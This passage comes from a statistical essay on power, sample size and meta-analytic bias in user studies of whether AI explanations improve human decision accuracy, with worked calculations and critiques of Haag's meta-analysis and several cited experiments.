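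Of the 33 studies, 17 had a low overall risk of bias, 12 raised some concerns and 4 had a high risk. Problems with assignment were common, because many papers didn't describe how participants were assigned or show that the groups were similar at the start. Some studies also excluded participants after assigning them, which can produce a false effect. For example, if explanations make the task longer, careless participants may be more likely to fail an attention check in the explanation group. Excluding them leaves that group with more diligent people, so it scores higher even if nobody learned anything from the explanations.

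The next table shows the added effect of explanations by risk of bias, in both versions of the meta-analysis. The last column gives p-values recalculated from the published intervals, assuming each interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Risk of bias | 2024 estimate | 2026 estimate | 95% interval, 2026 | Published p, 2026 | p implied by the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
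| Low | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Some concerns | −0.02 | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| High | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 | <0.01 | <0.01 |

The interval in the middle row includes zero, which is inconsistent with the p-value of 0.02, and rounding can't explain the gap. The minus sign is probably not a misprint, because 0.11 is in the middle of an interval from −0.04 to 0.25 but not of one from 0.04 to 0.25. Either the interval or the p-value must be wrong, and the article doesn't contain enough information to tell which. Until somebody checks the data, it is safer not to treat the effect in this group as significant. The p-value for low-risk studies doesn't quite match its interval either, but the effect is far from significant by either measure.

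Haag describes a clear trend in which the effect grows with the risk of bias, and the test for a difference between the three risk groups gives p = 0.02. But the effect may not rise at each step from low risk to some concerns to high risk. The difference between low risk and some concerns is 0.06, which is smaller than its standard error. In Haag's 2024 version, studies with some concerns had the lowest estimate of the three groups. In the comparison with no help, the low-risk studies had the larger effect, 0.62 against 0.37.

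The high-risk studies stand out in both versions, although the two share many experiments. Judging by the degrees of freedom, this group supplied only nine of the 68 comparisons, from at most four studies, so something other than poor methods, such as an easy task, could also explain the large effects. Without these studies, the pooled effect is 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15, p = 0.06). Although p is now above 0.05, the estimate has dropped by only 0.02, and the new interval overlaps almost completely with the old one. The best estimate is probably between 0.05 and 0.09, and the evidence for any benefit is weaker than p = 0.02 suggests. I² was still 53% after the exclusion, so study quality doesn't account for the differences between settings.

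"Low risk" is also a more generous label here than in the original tool. Haag gave it to studies whose only problem was the lack of a published plan, because registering a study in advance is uncommon in many fields. This is understandable, since a strict rating might have left very few low-risk studies. But a researcher without a plan can try several accuracy measures or exclusion rules and report the one that gives the best result. When the true effect is below 0.1, even a little selective reporting could produce most of the reported effect.

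### Whether unpublished results are missing

If journals reject null results, or researchers never write them up, the studies a reviewer finds will overstate the benefit. The distortion should be worst among small studies, because they need a large estimate to reach significance.

A funnel plot shows each estimate on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the most precise studies at the top. Small studies scatter widely at the bottom and large ones cluster near the average, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with null or negative results are missing, the lower left corner will be empty.

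Egger's test checks for this asymmetry by fitting a line:

estimate = *a* + *b* × standard error

If small studies don't differ systematically from large ones, *b* should be near zero. (The original version of the test divides both sides of the equation by the standard error, so software often reports *b* as an intercept.) Haag found a *b* of 0.27, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to 1.07 and p = 0.52, and concluded that selective publication was unlikely to have biased the results.

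That conclusion treats a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. A comparison of average size in Haag's data has a standard error of about 0.19. For such a comparison, a *b* of 0.27 would inflate the estimate by 0.05, more than half of the pooled 0.09. A *b* at the upper end of the interval would inflate it by 0.20, more than twice the pooled effect. The data fit a funnel in which the whole benefit is an artefact nearly as well as they fit one with no asymmetry.

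The test can also miss selective publication for reasons unrelated to sample size. Evidence that explanations backfire is publishable too, and if journals favour significant results in both directions, the missing studies will come from the middle of the funnel, which will stay roughly symmetrical. The average may then be about right, but τ will be too large. Splitting control groups also gives comparisons from a large experiment with many conditions the standard errors of smaller experiments, so the standard error becomes a poor indicator of how easily a study could have gone unpublished.

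Asymmetry can also arise without selective publication. Chen (2026), in *Evaluating methods for testing publication bias in meta-analyses with confounding covariates*, simulated meta-analyses of 20, 50 or 80 studies in which two study features affected the size of the effect and were also related to the sample size. In explanation experiments, one such feature might be how well participants are trained, since good training is easier to provide to 40 people in a laboratory than to 400 online. Egger-type tests are meant to give false alarms 5% of the time. They gave them in at least half of the simulations without selective publication when both features were strongly associated with small samples, the analysis ignored those features, and there was little other heterogeneity. When the features were more common in large studies, false alarms fell below 5%, and the same effect would make real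 selection harder to detect.

Chen found that a selection model was much less sensitive to this problem, with a false-alarm rate close to 5% in most conditions. Such a model assumes that studies with significant, favourable results always appear and that others appear with some lower probability, which it estimates along with the average effect and τ². Running one on Haag's comparisons would usefully supplement Egger's test, but the model would need some adaptation because Chen's simulated studies contributed one estimate each and many of Haag's contributed several.

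None of these methods can recover results that a reviewer knew about but couldn't use. Haag excluded eight reports because their authors didn't reply to his requests for a missing standard deviation. Eight is a lot compared with the 27 reports he included, and nobody knows whether the excluded results would have raised or lowered the average.

### What the AI-assistance groups saw

The estimate of 0.09 is meant to measure what an explanation adds to a prediction, but Haag's appendix shows that the control groups differed in what they saw. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues on reviews and law-school questions, the AI-assistance group saw the model's confidence as well as its prediction. So did the control group in an experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues, who asked visitors to an art festival whether mushrooms were edible.

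If the explanation group also saw the score, such an experiment measures what an explanation adds to a prediction with a score. If the explanation replaced the score, the experiment measures which of the two is more useful, and explanations could turn out less useful than scores even if they are more useful than showing neither.

Two other control groups are harder to justify. In Reingold and colleagues' study of fake hotel reviews, the appendix describes the control condition as predictions "with explanations", so the comparison measures the benefit of a different or fuller explanation. For Zhang and colleagues' income-prediction task, Haag took the control group from one experiment and the explanation group from another. Participants were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so any difference between the people in them counts as an effect of the explanation.

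Haag acknowledges that different baselines may have influenced the estimate, and says that he combined them to have a common reference condition and enough statistical power. Schemmer and colleagues allowed only bare predictions in their baseline, which meant counting confidence scores as explanations. Their published results can be used to avoid both problems for a small set of studies. Removing the two comparisons in which the explanation was a confidence score, and pooling the other nine with the same method, raises the added effect from 0.07 to 0.11. Its confidence interval is −0.19 to 0.41, and the prediction interval widens to about −0.8 to 1.0. These figures are recalculated and do not appear in their paper.

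The change in the average is small compared with its uncertainty, so nine comparisons can't show whether the baseline matters. With 68 comparisons, a reviewer could pool the experiments that used bare predictions separately from those that showed confidence scores, and leave out the two doubtful control groups. Haag offers the dataset on request.

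## Calculating how many participants a study needs

Haag estimated the added effect of explanations at 0.09 overall and at 0.05 in the studies with a low risk of bias. A single experiment needs thousands of participants to detect an effect that small. The calculation takes a few lines, and a reader can also run it in reverse to find the smallest effect a published study could have detected.

### A formula for two equal groups

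Suppose an experiment compares AI assistance with and without explanations, with *n* people in each group. For small effects, the standard error of the SMD is about √(2/*n*). At the usual two-sided 5% level, an estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all such experiments would land above the cut-off and half below it, so power would be 50%. For 80% power the true effect has to be larger. On a bell curve, 80% of values lie above the point that is 0.84 SDs below the centre. The true effect therefore has to be 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off:

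SMD = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives the number of people in each group:

*n* = 2 × 2.80² / SMD² ≈ 15.7 / SMD²

For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the constant rises from 15.7 to 21.0. The gains in the second column of the table are based on an assumed SD of 10 percentage points for individual scores.

| True SMD | Gain in accuracy | People per group, 80% power | Both groups, 80% power | People per group, 90% power |
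|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 points | 25 | 50 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 5 points | 63 | 126 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 2 points | 393 | 786 | 526 |
| 0.09 | 0.9 points | 1,940 | 3,880 | 2,590 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 points | 6,280 | 12,560 | 8,410 |

The formula divides by the square of the SMD, so halving the effect quadruples the sample. Its answers are very slightly too low because it treats the SD as known. For an SMD of 0.5, the formula gives 63 participants per group, while *Have I Got the Power?* (Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues, 2022), a guide for researchers who study how people interact with robots, reports 64, calculated with the program G*Power.

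These sample sizes include only people whose data enter the analysis, so a team that expects to exclude 10% of participants should recruit about 4,310 people to end up with 3,880. An experiment that tests three explanations against the same AI-assistance group has three chances of a false positive. If the researchers compensate by dividing the 5% cut-off by three, the constant rises to 20.9 and each group needs a third more people.

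### Which effect to plan for

Researchers must choose an SMD before they can calculate a sample size. Using a published estimate is natural but risky, because the estimate can be imprecise. Haag's 95% interval for the added effect runs from 0.01 to 0.16. An experiment needs about 610 people per group if the effect is 0.16 and about 157,000 per group if it is 0.01.

A small pilot study is even less useful for estimating the effect size. With 20 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.62 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, so a pilot can easily suggest a large benefit when there is none. A team that uses that inflated estimate to plan its main study will recruit far too few people.

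It is usually better to plan for the smallest effect of interest, which depends on the explanation's benefits and drawbacks rather than on earlier results. The bank with 100,000 loan decisions a year might accept a gain of half a percentage point in accuracy if the explanation costs almost nothing to display. With an SD of 10 points, that is an SMD of 0.05, and the experiment needs 6,280 people per group. If the explanation slows every decision down, the bank might require a gain of at least two points, and the experiment would need only 393 people per group.

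Planning a study to detect an effect of 0.2 is defensible even though the average effect is probably below 0.1, because true effects seem to vary a lot between settings and a particular explanation may do much better than average. But a team that plans for 0.2 and finds nothing significant has learned little about whether there is an effect of 0.09.

### What 50 people per group can detect

With 50 people per group, the standard error is √(2/50), or 0.2. The smallest effect the experiment can detect with 80% power is 2.80 × 0.2 = 0.56, which is larger than Cohen's "medium" effect and about six times Haag's average.

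If the true effect is 0.09, it is only 0.45 standard errors above zero, and power is about 7%. An estimate is significant in the right direction if it is at least 1.51 standard errors above the true effect, which has a probability of 6.6%. It is significant in the wrong direction if it is at least 2.41 standard errors below the true effect, which has a probability of 0.8%.

So an experiment of this size will probably miss the effect, and any significant result will be badly off. An estimate must be at least 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.39 in size to be significant, which is more than four times the true value. Significant estimates average about 0.48 in size, or 5.3 times the true value. About one significant result in nine (0.8% out of 7.4%) will indicate that explanations do harm when they actually help slightly.

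Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call a significant result with the wrong sign a Type S error, and the exaggeration of a significant result a Type M error, for magnitude. Both shrink as the sample grows. Here is what happens when the true effect is 0.09:

| People per group | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average size of a significant estimate | Significant results with the wrong sign |
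|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 0.39 | 0.48 | 11% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.28 | 0.34 | 5% |
| 200 | 15% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 500 | 30% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.1% |
| 1,940 | 80% | 0.06 | 0.10 | almost none |

As the sample size increases, significant estimates with the wrong sign become rare fairly quickly, but significant estimates continue to exaggerate the effect. With 500 people per group, which would be a huge experiment for this field, they are still nearly twice the true effect on average.

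Statisticians disagree about how useful these calculations are. Gelman and Carlin recommend doing them both before and after data collection. In *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, Lakens (2025) quotes a later comment in which Gelman says they have "rhetorical value". Lakens is surprised to learn that Gelman would not use the method in practice. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the calculations don't help researchers design a study or interpret its results, and that researchers should instead test whether an effect exceeds some minimum size.

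The critics are right that the calculations add nothing to a power analysis when deciding how many people to recruit, because power determines both error rates once the cut-off is fixed. Nor can the calculations correct a published estimate, because the correction depends on the true effect. With 50 people per group, significant results exaggerate an effect of 0.09 by a factor of 5.3 but an effect of 0.5 by a factor of only 1.2. The calculations are useful for showing how little a significant result from a small study is worth if the true effect is small. Many readers assume instead that an effect must be impressive if it reached significance with so few people.

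The 7% figure also assumes that the true effect in this experiment is 0.09. If true effects instead vary around 0.09 with an SD of roughly 0.19 (reconstructed from Haag's I²), some explanations help a lot or do substantial harm, and those effects are easier to detect. About 18% of experiments with 50 people per group would then give a significant result.

### An experiment planned for a medium effect

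Alufaisan and colleagues used groups of this size. They recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Half used census records to predict whether people had a high or low income, and half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Within each task, 50 people worked unaided, 50 saw a model's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an anchor (an if-then rule). After ten practice cases, each participant judged 50 cases.

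They chose the sample to have more than 80% power to detect a medium effect "for this design". But a design with six groups allows many tests, and their power varies. The test that matters for explanations compares two groups of 50, which gives about 70% power to detect a medium SMD of 0.5.

The study has even less power after the adjustment for testing several pairs of groups. It used Tukey's test, which requires a larger difference between each pair of groups so that false positives don't accumulate. Power for a medium effect falls to about 56% if the adjustment covered the three groups within a task, and to about 36% if it covered all six groups. For an effect of 0.09, power is 3% in the first case and 1% in the second.

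Adding explanations to AI assistance made no significant difference on either task. That comparison gave p = 0.28 for income, and every comparison on reoffending gave a p-value above 0.75. Alufaisan and colleagues write that the lack of a significant, practically relevant effect was "not due to lack of statistical power or ceiling performance". They support this by noting that nearly all participants scored above chance and well below 100%.

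That is good evidence against a ceiling effect, which occurs when people score so high that they have no room to improve, but it isn't evidence about power. The F-statistics in the paper imply that scores within each group had an SD of about 9.8 points. The standard error of a difference between two groups is therefore about 1.95 points, and a 95% interval extends 3.8 points on either side of the estimate. An SMD of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points, which is too small to distinguish from no gain in an experiment with that much noise.

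Even with the two tasks combined, the sample is too small to support the claim. With 100 people per condition, the power to detect an SMD of 0.40 is 80%, but the power to detect an SMD of 0.09 is still only about 10%.

The claim would be fair for a large effect, because the experiment would very probably have detected it if anchors had raised accuracy by 0.8 SDs on either task. The abstract is also worded more cautiously than the discussion, reporting only "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful impact.

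The group means that Schemmer and colleagues list for the reoffending task imply that explanations lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. With a standard error of 1.95, that difference would have an unadjusted p-value of about 0.05, and adjusting for all six groups would raise it to only about 0.35. The reported p-value is above 0.75, so the 3.9-point loss is doubtful, which is a problem for anyone who pools this experiment with others.

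Alufaisan and colleagues paid each participant $4, or $1,200 in total. At that rate, an adequate experiment with one task and 1,940 people in each of the two AI conditions would have cost about $15,500 in payments, plus the platform's fees. This is a lot for one comparison, but many research groups could afford it. Fewer could afford the same experiment with radiologists, whose time is more expensive.

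### How researchers choose their samples

Alufaisan and colleagues stated what effect they had planned for, which is unusual. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman reviewed 220 papers with XAI user studies published between 2012 and July 2022. They accepted almost any reason for a sample size, including a limited budget or consistency with earlier studies, but 194 of the papers (88%) gave none. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis. Only 11 of the 220 described their work as preliminary or exploratory, which might have excused the omission.

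Papers that justified their sample size tended to have larger samples (p = 0.009), but the correlation was weak (0.18). This doesn't show that doing the calculation makes people recruit more participants, because well-funded teams may be more likely both to run big studies and to report them carefully.

Studies have the smallest samples when their participants are hardest to recruit. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies, most of which recruited people with medical training. The average study had 34.5 participants. Among the quantitative studies, 21 (51%) had 16 or fewer, and only six of those 21 listed sample size as a limitation.

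An experiment that split 16 clinicians into two equal groups would have 80% power only for an SMD of about 1.5 or more. If the SD were 10 points, the explanation would have to raise accuracy by 15 points. The largest quantitative study in the review had 223 participants, enough to detect an SMD of 0.38 if split into two equal groups. However, many of these studies were not trying to measure decision accuracy, and a dozen doctors may be enough to find out whether doctors can read a chart.

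A larger sample also can't make up for a missing comparison. In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies and reported that most lacked features such as a comparison with a baseline, placebo explanations or a discussion of limitations. A placebo explanation looks real but contains no useful information, so it shows whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence.

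Researchers still commonly plan for a medium effect. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) described an experiment on a chatbot that tells people what an explanation can and cannot show. They assumed a medium effect (*f* = 0.25) and 80% power, which gave 53 people per condition and 318 in total. They analysed data from 316.

This sample was large enough for their purpose, which was to measure whether people understood the explanations. The effects were large, with the share of correct answers rising from 49% to 76% for one type of explanation and from 40% to 72% for another. If they had instead measured the added effect of explanations on decision accuracy, 53 people per group would have given them about 7% power to detect an effect of 0.09. A researcher who copies the sample size from a study like this one because it has a proper power analysis may get a number that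 suits a different outcome.

Related fields have the same problem. Bartlett and colleagues found that five of 68 papers with experiments from two conferences on human-robot interaction reported a power analysis. Three of the five did the analysis in advance, and two calculated power after seeing their results. One of the three that did it in advance gave its required sample only as fewer than 250 people, and recruited 49.

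### Why power calculated from the result adds nothing

Researchers can validly calculate a study's power after running it if the effect size comes from another source. For example, the power of Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment for an effect of 0.09 is as easy to calculate after the experiment as before it, because 0.09 comes from elsewhere. It is a mistake to put the study's own estimate into the formula as if it were the true effect. People often call the result "observed power" or "post-hoc power".

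The p-value determines observed power because both depend only on how many standard errors the estimate is from zero. A p-value of 0.05 means the estimate is 1.96 standard errors from zero, and a true effect of that size would give 50% power. A p-value of 0.01 gives an observed power of about 73%, 0.20 gives 25% and 0.62 gives 8%, regardless of the study's topic or number of participants.

Every non-significant result therefore has an observed power below about 50%. A researcher who writes "the difference was not significant (p = 0.20), but the study had only 25% power" has reported the same fact twice. Groß (2020), in *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies*, calls post-hoc power redundant for this reason. He also warns that it tends to be too high in small studies, because their effect estimates are often inflated.

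Replication Index's *The Use of "Post-Hoc Power" Calculations* (2026) defends calculating a study's power from its own results. Researchers often use the effect estimated in a finished study to plan a replication. If the replication has the same sample size and significance cut-off, its power is the same as the original's. The paper therefore argues that if the estimate is good enough to calculate the replication's power, it is also good enough to calculate the original's.

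The argument is sound, but it applies equally to using the estimate for planning. In an experiment with 50 people per group and an estimated effect of 0.3, the observed power is 32%. The 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.09 to 0.69, so the true power could be anywhere from 5% to 93%. The observed power is therefore too uncertain to use for judging the first study or choosing the size of the second.

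Groß suggests calculating power for several assumed effect sizes, using the actual number of participants. With 50 people per group, power is about 7% for an SMD of 0.09, 17% for 0.2 and 70% for 0.5. Readers can then use the figure for the effect they consider plausible. Once the results are in, the confidence interval is more useful because it shows which effects fit the data.

### When the required sample is out of reach

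Few teams can recruit 3,880 people, and hardly any can recruit that many doctors. Twenty laboratories could reach the total together by recruiting 194 participants each, provided that they all used the same task, model and explanation, and that each laboratory randomly assigned its own participants to conditions.

The laboratories could also use different tasks and explanations, to find out whether explanations help in general. But then the true effect would differ between laboratories, and recruiting more people in each wouldn't remove that variation. If the true effects had an SD of 0.19, twenty laboratories would have only about 39% power to detect an average effect of 0.09, and reaching 80% power would take about 55 laboratories. A collaboration therefore has to decide early whether to study one explanation or explanations in general.

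Teams can also pool their results without coordinating in advance. About 39 experiments with 50 people per group contain as many participants as one adequate experiment, although differences between settings would again raise the number needed. Pooling works only if the teams also publish their non-significant results, along with the mean, SD and size of every group. A small study planned for pooling doesn't have to answer the question by itself, and its researchers have less reason to search for a significant result.

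Another approach is to choose the sample for precision. A 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(2/*n*) on either side of the estimate, so an interval that extends a distance *h* needs

*n* = 7.7 / *h*²

people per group. For 0.2 on either side that is about 190 people per group, and for 0.1 it is about 770. If a team with 190 per group gets an estimate of exactly zero, its interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2. It can report that larger benefits and harms don't fit the data well, which is more informative than "no significant difference". A formal test of whether an effect is too small to matter needs a sample-size calculation of its own.

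Asking a narrower question may let a study detect smaller effects without recruiting more people. Alufaisan and colleagues divided 300 people into six groups. With two groups of 150, all doing the same task with AI assistance and only one group seeing explanations, they could have detected an SMD of 0.32, rather than 0.56, with 80% power. But they would not have measured the effect of the advice or covered a second task, and they would still have had only 12% power to detect an SMD of 0.09. Asking whether explanations help more in one situation than in another, however, usually takes far more people.

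A small study is sometimes still worth running. Bartlett and colleagues cite research with very old people, where a large sample may be impossible. They recommend reporting the power of the available sample, explaining why a larger one wasn't feasible, and wording the conclusions cautiously. They also raise an ethical concern about taking up people's time for a study that can yield little useful information, especially if the participants are children or otherwise vulnerable.

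They also worry about samples that are too large. With thousands of online participants, a trivial difference can become statistically significant, and recruiting more people than necessary wastes money. This is a reason to decide beforehand what size of added effect from explanations would matter, and to report the size found, but not to keep samples small, because a small experiment would miss even the small effects that do matter.

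All these calculations assume that each person contributes one score and works in one condition. Collecting more decisions from each person, or having people work in both conditions, can reduce the number of participants needed.

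## Designing the task and analysis to detect a small effect

The design of a study partly determines the spread of people's scores, which a sample-size calculation takes as given. Someone who makes 15 decisions gets a much noisier score than someone who makes 50, and comparing each person's scores across conditions removes differences in skill between people. The choice of cases and outcome also affects the size of the measured effect, because an explanation may help on some decisions and do harm on others.

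### What more decisions per person buy

Participants' scores differ partly because some people are better at the task and partly by luck. Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues (2019), in *Power contours*, separate these two sources in a formula for the SD of participants' mean scores:

SD = √(between-person variance + trial variance / *T*)

*T* is the number of trials, which here means decisions per person. More trials shrink only the second part.

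The reoffending task that Alufaisan and colleagues ran supplies realistic figures. Unaided participants made 50 decisions each and got 63.7% right on average, with an SD of 9.24 points. Each decision is right or wrong, so the trial variance is about 0.637 × 0.363 = 0.231. Over 50 decisions, luck alone would give scores an SD of √(0.231/50), or 6.8 points. Removing it leaves the part due to real differences between people:

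√(9.24² − 6.8²) = 6.3 points

So luck accounted for slightly more than half of the variance, even with 50 decisions per participant. The next table uses these figures to show what happens to a one-point gain in accuracy as the number of decisions changes. The last column applies the usual formula for 80% power.

| Decisions per person | SD of scores | SMD of a one-point gain | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
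| 8 | 18.1 points | 0.06 | 5,150 |
| 15 | 13.9 points | 0.07 | 3,030 |
| 30 | 10.8 points | 0.09 | 1,820 |
| 50 | 9.2 points | 0.11 | 1,340 |
| 100 | 7.9 points | 0.13 | 980 |
| No limit | 6.3 points | 0.16 | 610 |

Adding trials per participant reduces the number of participants needed by a lot at first, but the benefit then levels off. Baker and colleagues saw this pattern in data from 504 people who each made 100 choices in a card game. Going from 5 to 40 choices per person cut the number of people needed from 400 to 200, but going from 40 to 100 barely reduced it further.

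The best number of decisions per person depends on the cost of recruiting and instructing each participant. If that costs as much as 20 decisions, the cheapest design on the reoffending task has about 34 decisions per person. If participants are doctors who are hard to find but willing to stay for an hour, it makes sense to collect many more from each. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found a median of 30 trials, so the typical study is close to a sensible number.

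More trials can also reduce power if people change during the session. In the card game, players had to learn which decks paid well. They chose badly at first and well later, so their average over about the first 60 choices was close to chance, and power to detect a difference from chance was near zero. An explanation might also lower people's accuracy on the first 20 loan applications and raise it on the next 20, leaving the average unchanged. Plotting accuracy against trial number would reveal this. Of the ten studies in Berger and colleagues' set that told participants the right answers, only three examined how people's use of the AI changed across trials.

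### Why SMDs from different designs are not fully comparable

The number of decisions per person also complicates meta-analysis. In the table, the same one-point gain is an SMD of 0.07 in a study with 15 decisions per person and 0.11 in a study with 50, because scores based on more decisions are less noisy. Haag describes no adjustment for the number of decisions.

Differences in the number of trials probably explain little of the variation that Haag found. Changing the number of trials can make an effect larger or smaller but can't change its sign. When the average effect is only 0.09, the change is about 0.02 in either direction, which is small given that true effects seem to vary with an SD of about 0.19. The number of trials matters more for the benefit of explained AI assistance over no help, which is larger. An effect of 0.52 with 50 decisions per person would be about 0.35 with 15.

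Studies are easier to compare when researchers report the gain in percentage points, along with the standard deviation and the number of decisions per person. A reviewer can then pool the raw gains or adjust each standardized mean difference (SMD) for the number of decisions. A team planning a new study can also judge whether a borrowed SMD fits its design. If the SMD came from a study with 50 decisions per person and the new study will have 15, the team should expect a smaller SMD.

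### Why decisions from one person are not independent

Fifty people who make 50 decisions each produce 2,500 decisions, but these contain less information than 2,500 decisions by different people. If someone is good at the task, all of their decisions are more likely to be right. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the total variance in single decisions that comes from differences between people. The design effect is the factor by which it inflates the variance of a group's mean:

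design effect = 1 + (*T* − 1) × ρ

On the reoffending task, ρ is only about 0.017, but with 50 decisions per person the design effect is 1.85, so the 2,500 decisions carry about as much information as 1,350 independent ones. Ignoring this correlation makes the standard errors too small by a factor of 1.36 and raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 15%.

The simplest remedy is to calculate one score per person and compare the groups' scores. A mixed-effects model keeps the individual decisions and adds a term for each person:

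log-odds of a correct decision = baseline + explanation effect + person + case

The person and case terms account for differences in people's skill and in the difficulty of cases, respectively. When everyone makes the same number of decisions, the model and the simple comparison usually produce similar results. The model is more useful when people complete different numbers of cases, or when the researcher wants to know whether the effect of explanations varies by type of case.

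The number of cases also limits a study's precision. If an explanation's benefit varies from case to case with an SD of 10 points, and every participant sees the same 24 cases, the average benefit on those cases estimates the benefit on cases in general with a standard error of 10/√24, or about 2 points. Recruiting more people will not reduce this error. Alufaisan and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing a new random set of cases for each participant. When all participants see the same cases, the statistical model should let the explanation's effect vary by case, or the standard error it produces will be too small.

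### A worked example: p = 0.02 from 84 people

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the fat content of each of 24 meals exceeded a given percentage. Eighteen participants worked unaided, 19 saw a simulated AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation. Accuracy was 74% with explanations and 68% without them (F(1, 2014) = 5.10, p = 0.02).

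The second number in the brackets is the residual degrees of freedom, which here equals the number of observations minus two. The 84 people with AI advice made 84 × 24 = 2,016 decisions, which gives 2,014. The methods section mentions an ordinary analysis of variance (ANOVA) for comparisons between groups but no mixed-effects model, so the test seems to have treated every decision as independent. With one score per person, the residual degrees of freedom would have been 82.

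How much this matters depends on ρ for the meal task. If ρ was 0.017, as on the reoffending task, the design effect is 1.4 and the p-value rises from 0.02 to about 0.06. If ρ was 0.05, the p-value is about 0.13. The six-point estimate doesn't change, but it is much less certain than p = 0.02 implies. The uneven groups also reduce precision. Groups of 65 and 19 are as informative as two groups of 29, which have 80% power to detect an SMD of about 0.73.

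Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with an almost identical set-up and report the same pattern of significance in the main results, which makes a fluke less likely. They also analysed another comparison correctly. Each person in the explanation group saw two kinds of explanation, and the repeated-measures ANOVA comparing them had 64 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of people.

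### Testing each person with and without explanations

In a within-subject design, each person works in both conditions on different cases. How much precision this gains depends on *r*, the correlation between people's scores in the two conditions. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of how people judge headlines, gives a formula for the standard error of a within-subject SMD. For small effects it is close to

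√(2(1 − *r*) / *n*)

where *n* is the total number of people. The sample needed for 80% power is therefore about

*n* = 15.7 × (1 − *r*) / SMD²

A between-subject design needs 31.4 / SMD² people in total. A within-subject design needs half as many even with *r* = 0, and a quarter as many with *r* = 0.5.

Part of this saving comes from collecting twice as many decisions from each person, so a fair comparison holds the number of decisions per person fixed. On the reoffending task, detecting a one-point gain takes 2,680 people if each makes 50 decisions in one condition, but about 1,450 if each makes 25 in each of the two conditions.

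That figure assumes an *r* of 0.30, which follows from the variances above if the explanation helps everyone equally. The correlation is low because a score based on only 25 decisions is noisy. A team that assumed *r* = 0.8 would recruit about 410 people and have only 32% power. Researchers should estimate *r* from earlier data with a similar number of trials before choosing a sample size.

The gain from explanations may also differ between people. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, which concerns people's tendency to believe repeated statements, models each person as having their own average and their own effect. If the gain has an SD of 5 points across people, the required sample rises from 1,450 to about 1,650.

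Researchers can also enter the wrong effect size into planning software. For within-subject designs, the software often asks for *d*z, which divides the mean difference by the SD of each person's difference between conditions rather than by the SD of the scores, as the ordinary SMD does. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* notes that a correlation of 0.8 makes *d*z about 1.5 times as large as the ordinary SMD. With the *r* of 0.30 above, *d*z is about 15% smaller than the SMD. At either correlation, a researcher who enters Haag's 0.09 as *d*z will get the wrong sample size.

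The main risk is that people carry over what they learn, which is why Haag excluded within-subject experiments. Researchers usually show half the participants explanations first and the other half explanations second. This balances practice and fatigue, but not learning from the explanations. Suppose explanations raise accuracy by 2 points, and people who see them first keep half of that gain afterwards. Those people will show a difference of 1 point between conditions, while people who see explanations second will show 2, so the study will estimate the effect at 1.5 points instead of 2.

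A within-subject design is a good choice when participants will learn little from the cases or already know the task well. If learning is likely, the team can compare only the first block of each person's decisions, which is a between-subject experiment with less data. The team should decide in advance when to do this, because a test for carry-over itself has low power.

### How correct advice dilutes the effect

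Explanations are supposed to help people notice when the model is wrong. But models are usually right, so most decisions in an experiment give this benefit no chance to appear. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of cases. Explanations help people get 10 points more of these right, but they also make people doubt good advice, which costs 2 points on the other 80%. The net gain is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 points

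With 50 decisions per person and an SD of 9.24 points, detecting a gain of 0.4 points takes about 8,400 people per group. Detecting the 10-point gain in accuracy on the model's errors takes only about 73 people per group. This assumes that people get about 40% of the ten errors they each see right, and that their true accuracy on these errors varies with an SD of 15 points.

Buçinca and colleagues' comparison of two kinds of explanation shows this pattern in real data. One kind showed similar meals and the other listed the ingredients the AI recognised. When the AI was wrong, people got 63% right with similar meals and 48% with ingredients (p = 0.01). When it was right, they got 78% right with similar meals and 81% with ingredients. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, as in the companion experiment, the 15-point advantage of similar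 meals on its errors shrinks to 1.5 points overall.

However, accuracy on the model's errors is a poor outcome by itself, because an explanation that made people reject all advice would score very well on it. Researchers should report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect advice, together with the model's error rate. A reader can then calculate the net effect for a system with a different error rate, assuming people would respond to correct and incorrect advice as they did in the study. In the invented example, explanations have no net effect on accuracy when the model is wrong on one case in six. With an error rate of 10%, they would lower accuracy by 0.8 points.

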